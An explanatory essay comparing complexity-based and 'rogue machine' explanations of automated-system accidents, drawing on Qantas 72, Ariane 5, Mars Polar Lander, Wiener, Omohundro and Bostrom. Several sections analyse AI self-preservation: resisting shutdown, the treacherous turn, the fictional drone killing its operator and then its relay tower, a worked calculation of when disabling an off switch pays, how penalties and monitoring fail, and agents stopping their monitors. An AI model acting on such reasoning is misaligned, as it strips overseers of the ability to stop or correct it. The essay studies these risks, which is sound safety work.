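# Causes of accidents in large automated systems: complexity and rogue-machine explanations compared

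## How automated systems cause harm, and two ways to explain it

Automated systems fly aircraft, aim air defence missiles and trade shares. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to complete a task in a series of actions, also write and run computer programs. These systems occasionally cause harm that nobody intended. Safety engineers mostly trace such accidents to design and organisation, such as instructions that did not fit the situation, parts that worked badly together, or operators who misread the machine. Some AI researchers worry instead about a machine that pursues a goal against the people who run it. The two explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which one fits a given accident.

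People have described at least one accident in both ways. On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on his control stick, but according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, this had no effect for almost two seconds. Nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, though not as far. Sullivan has called the event a "psychotic takeover", and in the Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72* he describes an onboard computer that "went rogue".

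The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a gap in the design of the A330's flight control computers. The computers push the nose down when they register a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, because a wing stalls if that angle gets too high. One of the three units that supply flight data had begun to send false readings, or spikes, including false angles of attack. The designers had allowed for false readings. If one unit's value differed sharply from the others, the computers set it aside and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. But nobody had allowed for a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as that interval ran out, and when one came, the computers used the false value. It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340.

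Airbus closed the gap by redesigning the algorithm. That repair would do little against a machine that had the aim of overriding its pilots.

### The control loop

Engineers picture an automated system as a loop. On the A330, sensors measure airspeed, angle of attack and other quantities. The controller, here the flight control computers, uses these readings to maintain a model of the process it controls. This model includes a running estimate of what the aircraft is doing and rules for how it will respond to commands. The controller compares the estimate with its goal and issues a command, which an actuator turns into movement, in this case of surfaces on the tail. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and this feedback updates the model before the next command.

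The pilots supervise the computers, watching the displays, changing the settings and taking over when they have to. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that pilots need a model of the aircraft and a model of the automation. She also lists the ways such a loop can lose control, with at least one at every point in the loop. The last three examples in the table come from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for finding hazards before they cause accidents.

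| Point in the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It gives a wrong value, or none | A data unit on Qantas 72 sent out false angles of attack |
| Model of the process | It does not match the real state | A pilot takes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one |
| Goal and control rule | They leave out a hazard, or produce the wrong command in some situation | The A330's algorithm could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
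| Actuator | It does not carry out the command, or does so too late | On an airliner in 2013, a battery fault produced smoke and also cut the power to the valves for clearing it |
| Feedback | It is missing or late | Pilots in a flight simulator could not feel the nose dip as they braked, so they pressed harder and broke the pedals |
| Human supervisor | The supervisor has a wrong picture of the automation | Pilots landing in Moscow in 2012 added engine power to slow down, expecting thrust reversers that had not deployed |

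In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson says a wrong model is the most common cause of accidents that start with an unsafe command. The most likely account of how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 illustrates this, and Thomas (2024) traces it through the control loop in *STPA Introduction*. In this account, the lander's legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, and sensors in the legs gave a touchdown signal. The software's model switched from "in the air" to "on the ground". Its rule for being on the ground was to shut off the engines at once, so it shut them off while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

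### Accidents, hazards and specifications

Nothing on the lander had broken, but its loss still counts as an accident. Safety engineers define an accident as an unintended event that causes loss, whether or not any part of the system broke. The loss can be lives, money or a spacecraft. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident if outside conditions are unfavourable. A chemical plant leaking poison gas is in a hazardous state whatever the weather, but whether anybody dies may depend on the wind. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can do something about the state of the system but can't control outside conditions.

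A specification is the written or implied statement of what a system must do and under what conditions. A component fails when it does not meet its specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody built them to stop a car in that distance. The lander's software had not failed either. Its programmers had learned that a signal from the legs would mean a landing, and they wrote the software accordingly.

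In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson therefore separates accidents caused by component failure from interaction accidents, which arise between parts that each behave as designed. In a mild example from the handbook, an anti-theft device brought a car ferry service in Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. It disabled the cars when the ferries moved, so nobody could drive them off at the other end. Many accidents combine both kinds. On Qantas 72, one of three data units failed, but the other two worked normally throughout the flight, and the flight control computers executed their algorithm as written.

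Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. It is easy to assume that the one brings the other, and train doors are a simple way to see that it does not. Imagine a door controller that opens the doors every single time the train stops, including in a tunnel, because nobody wrote "only at a platform" into the specification. That controller is perfectly reliable and it is dangerous. Now imagine one whose circuits break every week, and which holds the doors shut whenever they do. Passengers miss their stops and nobody falls onto the track, so this controller is unreliable but safe. Better circuits would cure the second controller and leave the first exactly as dangerous as before. (The second is safe only until there is a fire. Doors must also open anywhere in an emergency,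 and Leveson uses them as a case of safety requirements that conflict with each other.)

### The two explanations

The complexity explanation holds that large automated systems cause accidents because nobody can foresee everything they will do. Designers write specifications for the situations they can imagine, but software lets them connect far more parts than anyone can keep in mind, and eventually the parts interact in a way nobody tested. Operators who should catch the problem may misunderstand the automation, often because of misleading displays. Designers and operators also work within organisations that have budgets and deadlines. On this view, accidents can happen even when no part is broken and no machine has a goal that its makers would disown. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, arguing that accidents are unavoidable in some systems. Mike Walker, who led the Qantas 72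 investigation, told Flight Safety Australia that technology has made flying safer but that "increasing the complexity of your design can increase the risk". The remedies are better specifications, simpler designs, clearer displays and different management.

Supporters of the complexity explanation can cite Leveson, who writes in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is an expert's recollection rather than a published count, and the claim is easy to satisfy because, after an accident, somebody can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it. Even so, 40 years without a clear exception is hard to dismiss.

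The rogue-machine explanation is about systems that work out their own steps towards a goal. Developers train modern AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out its aims line by line. This training may leave a system with a misaligned goal, an aim that it consistently acts on but that the developers did not intend. A capable system with such a goal would have reason to conceal it, get around restrictions and avoid being shut down, because these help with almost any aim. None of this requires malice or consciousness. The harm would look different from a malfunction because the system would pursue its goal competently. If people blocked one route, it would try another, and it might behave well for as long as it detected that somebody was watching. Clearer displays would not remove this danger, so supporters of the explanation look for training methods that produce the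 intended aims, and for controls that hold even if the system is working against them.

By that description, Qantas 72 is a poor example of a rogue machine, and supporters of the rogue-machine explanation don't need to claim it. The flight control computers followed a fixed rule when they pushed the nose down in response to particular numbers, and the command lasted less than two seconds. Sullivan's word "rogue" fairly describes what it was like to hold a control stick that did nothing, but it doesn't help an engineer work out where the command came from.

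### What investigators mean by a cause

Much of the evidence about automated systems comes from accident investigations, and aviation has detailed international rules for them. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country where an accident happens is usually responsible for the investigation and gives the work to a specialised, independent authority. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative to take part. The final report sets out the facts, the analysis, the causes or contributing factors and the safety recommendations. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) gives a target of twelve months for publishing it, but the ATSB took just over three years to publish its report on Qantas 72. The ATSB had help from Airbus and from Northrop Grumman, which made the data unit. These companies knew the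 equipment best but also had an interest in the result.

The only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents. But some governments have halted investigations or handed them to other bodies. In response, ICAO tightened its rules in March 2026, and the changes take effect in November 2028.

In 2008, ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* recommended defining causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof" that led to the accident. Under this definition, naming a cause does not assign fault. Every event has earlier events behind it, so the investigator has to choose where to stop. Leveson calls this choice a stopping rule and says investigators usually stop at an event of a familiar kind, a departure from a standard, the first thing somebody knows how to fix, or whatever the organisations involved find politically acceptable. The Danish safety researcher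 Jens Rasmussen suggested that so many causal chains end with an operator because it is hard to trace a cause back "through" a human being. Sometimes investigators lack the evidence to go back any further. The ATSB found that the data unit on Qantas 72 had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault, electromagnetic interference and a high-energy particle from the atmosphere, but could not show that any of them had triggered the error.

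The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much freedom there is in choosing an explanation. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R into the navigation computer. R was Rozo's label on the approach chart, but in the computer it stood for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Besides pilot error, Leveson gives six other explanations in *Engineering a Safer World*, among them the mismatch between chart and computer, the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, and an investigator who recorded only pilot error would have given nobody a reason to fix the other problems.

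That sort of omission can kill people. In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft had led to a modification for its flight control computers, but nobody had labelled the computers a "cause" of those incidents, so the modification was recommended rather than mandatory. The airline had decided to wait until the computers next needed repair to install it. The question of what to name as a cause came up again after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

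Concluding that "the computer went rogue" can end an inquiry as early as concluding "pilot error" does. Supporters of the complexity explanation can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an AI agent really did pursue a goal against its operators. An investigator could still trace the goal to a badly chosen measure in training, and the measure to a deadline, and then classify the whole case as a specification error. Each side would be right about part of this chain of causes. They would disagree only about the middle of it, over whether the system was consistently pursuing an aim that nobody intended and would have found another way if this one had been blocked. A report on a single accident can rarely settle that. Settling it takes repeated trials in which investigators change the obstacles and record what the system does next.

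## The case that a machine may act against its operators

### Three meanings of "rogue"

People call a machine "rogue" in three different situations. In films, the machine wants to harm people. In the arguments of AI researchers, it competently pursues a wrongly stated goal and harms whoever is in the way. In headlines, the word often describes an ordinary malfunction that looked like a revolt to the people nearby, as on Qantas Flight 72. The rogue-machine explanation requires only a competent machine with the wrong goal, so showing that a machine had no malice does not refute it.

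HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known rogue machine. HAL reports a fault in an antenna, apparently by mistake, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, then kills one of them, locks the other out of the ship and cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, uses the case to discuss the ethics of murder by machines. The film leaves HAL's motives unclear, and viewers can easily take HAL for a villain.

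Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, explains HAL's behavior in his novel. HAL's basic task was to pass on information accurately, but it also had orders to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts. It could not do both, and it began to make errors. According to the LitCharts study guide to *2001*, HAL might still have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. With the crew dead, it would have had nobody left to deceive. The trouble began with a specification error, since nobody had checked the two requirements against each other, and ended with a machine working competently against its crew.

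The 2023 drone story is also fiction, although many people believed it for about a day. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

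None of this had happened, even in simulation. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a notice to its website on 2 June in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed to The War Zone, in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton still maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

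Experts were less sure. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, 2023) that systems trained by reward often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. More often they follow instructions literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the drone story could have happened as Hamilton told it.

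The story leaves a lot unexplained. The War Zone asked how the drone could attack without permission if every strike needed a human's approval, and why its designers had deducted points for attacks on friendly targets instead of blocking them. Someone would also have had to program the simulation so that the drone could destroy the operator and the tower. And a drone that learned only by trial and error would have had to hit the operator by chance before it could learn that doing so raised its score.

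The story therefore provides no evidence about real systems, but it does describe a mechanism clearly. The tower is the interesting part, because a penalty for one way of getting around the operator left another open.

### From Wiener to Bostrom

The serious argument that a machine may act against its operators goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It recorded past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position according to what had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat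 the person who had programmed it.

Wiener worried most about speed. A machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, and an off switch is little use to an operator who learns too late that it was needed. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information about the position of his limbs.

Wiener was also concerned about what people ask machines to do, since a machine's speed matters less if it is doing the right thing. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. He advised people building a machine they cannot interrupt to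 check first that the purpose they give it is what they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Neither machine resists anyone. The factory keeps making bottles until its owner notices because its specification was wrong and the feedback came late. A supporter of the complexity explanation could accept all of this. Wiener came closer to describing a rogue machine when he wrote that a slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

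In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the example of a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible. The robot can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so it might resist being unplugged because staying on serves its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

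By the same reasoning, the robot would tend to seek more computing power, and money for books and tutors, because these would improve its chess. It would also resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder. An essay in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

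Restrictions might not help much. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation, Omohundro considers stopping a system from modifying itself by blocking access to its own code. He says that if modifying itself would serve its goals, "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve", perhaps by building another program to do the forbidden work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any final goal. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system might have nearly any aim, however trivial. He described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak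 and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term for systems that seem to share their developers' aims in training but reveal different priorities once they are in use and capable enough.

If treacherous turns are possible, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good aims. This is a fair warning, but it also makes the rogue-machine explanation hard to refute, because the explanation is about as consistent with good behaviour as with bad. To test it, investigators need a prediction that could turn out to be false.

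### The core step in numbers

Suppose that a system assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and 0 to not finishing it, and that there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it can disable its off switch, using time and effort that reduce the value by 0.02, it will certainly finish, and its expected value is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A system that picks the action with the higher expected value will therefore disable the switch.

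In general, such a system resists whenever the chance of being stopped, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than what it loses by resisting. Here, it resists if that loss is below 0.10. The calculation includes no fear of death or dislike of the operators. But small changes to the set-up can reverse the result.

| Situation | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
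|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The chance that somebody stops the system is 1%, not 10% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Operators catch one attempt in ten and end the task | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| The system values stopping on request at 0.9, not 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Each change corresponds to a safety measure, and each measure has a weakness. A penalty works only on the action it names. Hamilton's imaginary trainers penalized killing the operator, but destroying the tower still carried little penalty. Catching attempts works if the system expects to be caught, but a system that can tell when nobody is watching will calculate a different payoff at those times. Giving a value to stopping on request works in this example if the value is above 0.8. Above 1, the system would do better by getting itself stopped than by finishing the task, so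 its designers would have to set the value between 0.8 and 1.

### Premises and objections

This calculation applies only to a system that compares actions by their expected results. Many automated systems do not do this; the A330's flight control computers, for example, followed a rule. Omohundro argues that the design hardly matters in the long run, because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and a system that can improve itself would remove them.

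This answer gives a system a reason to be consistent but doesn't specify what it should be consistent about. A machine that always prefers to stop when its operators ask has consistent preferences, so nobody can exploit it by leading it around a cycle of choices. Humans have been under evolutionary pressure for a very long time, yet most do not pursue a single goal at all costs.

The system's model of the world must also include the switch and the people who might use it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches through chess moves, and pulling out a plug is not a chess move. The objection is right about chess programs but much weaker against an AI agent, which searches through commands on a real computer. Some of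 those commands stop other programs, which may include the agent's monitor. An agent that could find such a command would not necessarily use it, which is one reason the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 matter to the argument.

Resistance also has to be possible and easy enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system, but says that this depends on the system and the constraints on it. It concludes that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. Resistance would be very difficult for a drone whose weapons had a separate cut-off that its software couldn't reach. Omohundro would reply that the drone will treat the cut-off as a problem to solve. It may, but it may not succeed. The difficulty of resisting depends on how capable the system is compared with its safeguards,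 so a cut-off that worked last year may fail against a more capable system.

Finally, the argument requires that nothing else in the system's goal outweigh the gain from resisting. Omohundro built this condition into his definition of a drive, and he recommends giving machines cooperative goals and placing them under laws with real enforcement. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that would themselves restrain a system, such as using as few resources as possible. Some of Bostrom's critics expect any highly intelligent system to arrive at ethical behaviour. Greater intelligence would help the system in the example calculate 0.98 and 0.90 more accurately, but it would not change which number was higher unless it also changed what the system valued. These critics would have to explain why it would.

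In practice, it is hard to build in a counterweight, such as a goal of stopping when asked. Because developers train modern AI by reward, they can't read its goal directly. They have to infer from the system's behavior whether it values stopping when asked or does so only when it gives up little by stopping. Of the four premises, I expect this one to decide whether the argument holds for current AI agents, since they clearly plan and many of them have access to real computers.

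### Misunderstood goals among other risks

A year after Bostrom's book, the senior AI researchers Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz took a broader view. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) listed five kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth. The apprentice, whom Wiener had also used as an example, enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. In the modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. For shared control, Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents in which pilots took over from the autopilot and misunderstood the situation.

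In their view, many stories about superintelligent machines out of control are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which people fail to instruct the machine correctly. They wanted machines that work out what people intend, and that stop and "ask for directions" when unsure. They doubted that AI could set off an explosion of ever more intelligent machines, because computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They still wanted computer scientists to study loss of control, even if the risk seemed very small and far in the future.

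Grey and Segerie sort the same material differently. They count a system that satisfies its instructions but violates their intention as misaligned, and treat accidents from unexpected interactions as a factor that worsens every other risk. The car on the way to the airport is therefore misaligned in their scheme and badly instructed in the other. Since the car behaves the same way in both, an investigator needs questions that don't depend on the label.

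### Four questions for a real case

A fixed rule or a broken part can produce the same action as a plan. To check whether a system selected an action because it served a goal, investigators can change the goal, keep the situation the same and see whether the action changes.

An investigator can ask whether the machine modeled its operators' wishes and acted against them. Wiener's bottle factory contains no representation of what its owner wants. Hamilton's drone would have needed one, at least enough to recognize that the operator was forbidding strikes. Records of an AI agent's reasoning can help answer this question, as can comparing what the agent does when it has been told to stop with what it does when it has not.

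Omohundro's argument can be tested by checking whether the behaviour persisted when obstacles changed. If he is right, a system that meets a barrier will look for a way round it. There is no reason to expect a malfunction to reappear in a new form with the same result.

The complexity explanation predicts that a corrected specification or interface would have prevented the accident. Such a correction is too easy to find in hindsight, so it should be one that somebody could have written down beforehand, and it should be more specific than "do not have bad goals".

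| Case | Served a goal? | Acted against operators' known wishes? | Persisted? | Would a correction have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | No, it followed a fixed rule | No | No sign of it | Yes, a better algorithm |
| The Tetris program | Yes | No sign of it | Unknown | Probably, by removing the pause button |
| HAL 9000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by dropping the order to conceal |
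| The drone, as Hamilton told it | Yes | Yes | Yes, it attacked the tower | The trainers' first correction did not |

HAL has a "yes" in every column. It turned on the crew because of the conflicting orders Clarke describes, and the crew had such trouble stopping it because it was competent. Correcting the orders before launch would have saved the astronauts, but once HAL had begun to act, they needed a way into the ship that it did not control. The surviving astronaut got in through an emergency airlock that he could open by hand.

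## Specification errors: systems that do what they were told

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on its crew because of its orders. Real software also causes accidents by following its instructions, but usually without any plan. It applies a rule that someone wrote with a slightly different situation in mind.

### Why software does not wear out

Brake pads wear thin and relays corrode, and two relays from the same batch will probably break at different times. A program doesn't change with use. Given the same inputs and stored values, it produces the same result on its ten-thousandth run as on its first. If the ten-thousandth run causes an accident, the fault was there all along, and the inputs that exposed it had not come up before. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson describes software as the design of a machine without the physical machine, and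 asks what it would mean for a design to fail.

This makes spares, the engineer's usual defence against breakdowns, less effective. Suppose a part breaks at random on one flight in 1,000. If two such parts break independently, both will break on the same flight about once in a million flights. But if a program has a fault that shows up on one flight in 1,000, a second copy with the same inputs will fail on the same flights, so it gives no protection. Spares can even add faults. Leveson cites flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control system. Every software problem came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

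Leveson writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that almost all the software-related accidents of the previous two decades came from flawed requirements. The programmers had built what the requirements described, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

In support, she cites Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), which examined 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers caught these errors before the software went into use, so the errors that go undetected and cause accidents may be a different mix.

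### Four kinds of fault

A specification can have a **missing case**, a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. Leveson describes a military aircraft whose computer kept the load even by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks in a balanced order. It also released them when the aircraft was upside down, so the bomb or tank dented the wing and rolled off. A test pilot told an F-16's computer to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway, and it did.

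A specification can also contain a wrong assumption about the environment. At a chemical plant in England, the programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong. This assumed that leaving the controls alone was safe. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Similarly, the clock error in the Patriot air defence system grew the longer a battery ran, and was harmless only under the conditions its designers expected.

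A **proxy** is a measurement that a system uses in place of the condition that matters. No sensor directly detects that an aircraft is on the ground, so designers use a switch in the landing gear. MCAS, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, used one sensor's reading as a proxy for the aircraft's actual angle of attack.

**Reuse outside the original conditions** can make a good rule unsuitable even if the code stays the same. Each of the next three accidents involves several of these faults.

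### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

Pilots slow an A320 with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers or spoilers that opened fully in flight could bring an aircraft down, so the designers locked them until there was evidence of a landing. The pilots could not override the lock. The spoilers could extend only if this condition was true:

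**(left strut compressed AND right strut compressed) OR (left wheel speed above 72 knots AND right wheel speed above 72 knots)**

The struts are the shock absorbers of the main landing gear, and each needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress. The reversers could deploy only when both struts were compressed. The brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

On most landings the wheels spin up, the weight settles and the condition is met almost at once. At Warsaw, the tower had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew had added speed as a precaution. They expected a crosswind from the right, so they lowered the right wing into it and touched down on the right wheel, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. But the wind had changed to a tailwind, and the aircraft's ground speed was 170 knots.

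| Term in the condition | In the first seconds after touchdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right strut compressed | True | It took the first contact |
| Left strut compressed | False | The left wheel was in the air, and later carried too little weight |
| Right wheel above 72 knots | Probably false | The tyre was sliding on a film of water |
| Left wheel above 72 knots | False | The wheel was in the air, and later on the same water |

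Each bracket needs both of its terms, so the raised left wheel was enough to make the whole condition false. Even with the wings level, the spoilers would have stayed locked for about four seconds while the aircraft slowed down, because the lift they would have removed was keeping too much weight off the landing gear. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at an airspeed of 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, and two struts needed 12.6.

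The left strut compressed nine seconds after the right one, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the brakes began to work about four seconds later.

Leyman, an engineer with past connections to Airbus, also calculated what would have happened if one factor at a time had been different. As flown, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. If the condition had accepted one main wheel and the nose wheel, as it did on the A330 and A340, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 metres. If the crew had crossed the start of the runway at 20 knots above the normal approach speed instead of 29, it would have needed 2,700 metres. Either change would have kept it on the runway, and Leyman saw no point in singling out one cause. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the aircraft's design had affected the crew's actions.

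Leyman heard informally about two changes after the accident. Lufthansa temporarily recommended landing with less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces lift near the ground. Airbus introduced logic that removed part of the lift immediately on touchdown but left enough for the pilots to abandon the landing.

### Ariane 5, 1996

Unlike the A320's rule, the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 was written for a different vehicle, an older rocket on which it had worked well. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into its launch sequence, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded.

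The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software in both units converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer. A 16-bit signed integer can be at most 32,767, and when the number passed that limit, the conversion produced an error.

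The specification required the system to respond to any error by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down the processor. This makes sense if a component has broken at random, because the backup can take over. But the backup was running the same software on the same flight, and it had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so far sideways to the airflow that it broke up.

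The conversion served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It belonged to a function that aligned the measuring unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch crew could restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The number could not reach the limit in those 40 seconds on Ariane 4, but it could on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

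Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody seems to have checked this belief against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Tests of the unit therefore didn't include the trajectory either, and tests of the whole flight control system used a simulation in place of the real unit.

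The Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, adding trajectory data to specifications and tests, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also said a sensor should keep sending its best estimate rather than stop, and that engineers should treat software as faulty until the best available methods showed it was correct. NASA now advises using backup software that is simpler than the main software and different from it, especially in its requirements and tests.

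### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its engines shut down 40 metres above the ground in response to a false touchdown signal from its legs. The legs had produced the signal when they unfolded about a minute earlier, at an altitude of 1,500 metres. It lasted only a few hundredths of a second, so the lander must have stored it.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct what happened. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) finds "little doubt" about the probable cause, although the board could not rule out others.

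Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the software read every 10 milliseconds. After two "touchdown" readings in a row from one leg, the software stored a "yes" for that leg. In tests, the jolt of unfolding typically produced false signals lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more always did. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a signal that would have shut down the engines.

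| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored value | Shutdown allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No touchdown | No | No |
| Legs unfold at 1,500 metres | Touchdown, briefly | Yes | No |
| A fraction of a second later | No touchdown | Yes | No |
| Radar detects 40 metres | No touchdown | Yes | Yes, so the engines stop |

The software did check for broken sensors at 40 metres and would have ignored any that was still signalling touchdown. The sensors were reading correctly by then, so they passed, but the stored value was still "yes" because the program had no instruction to reset it. With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

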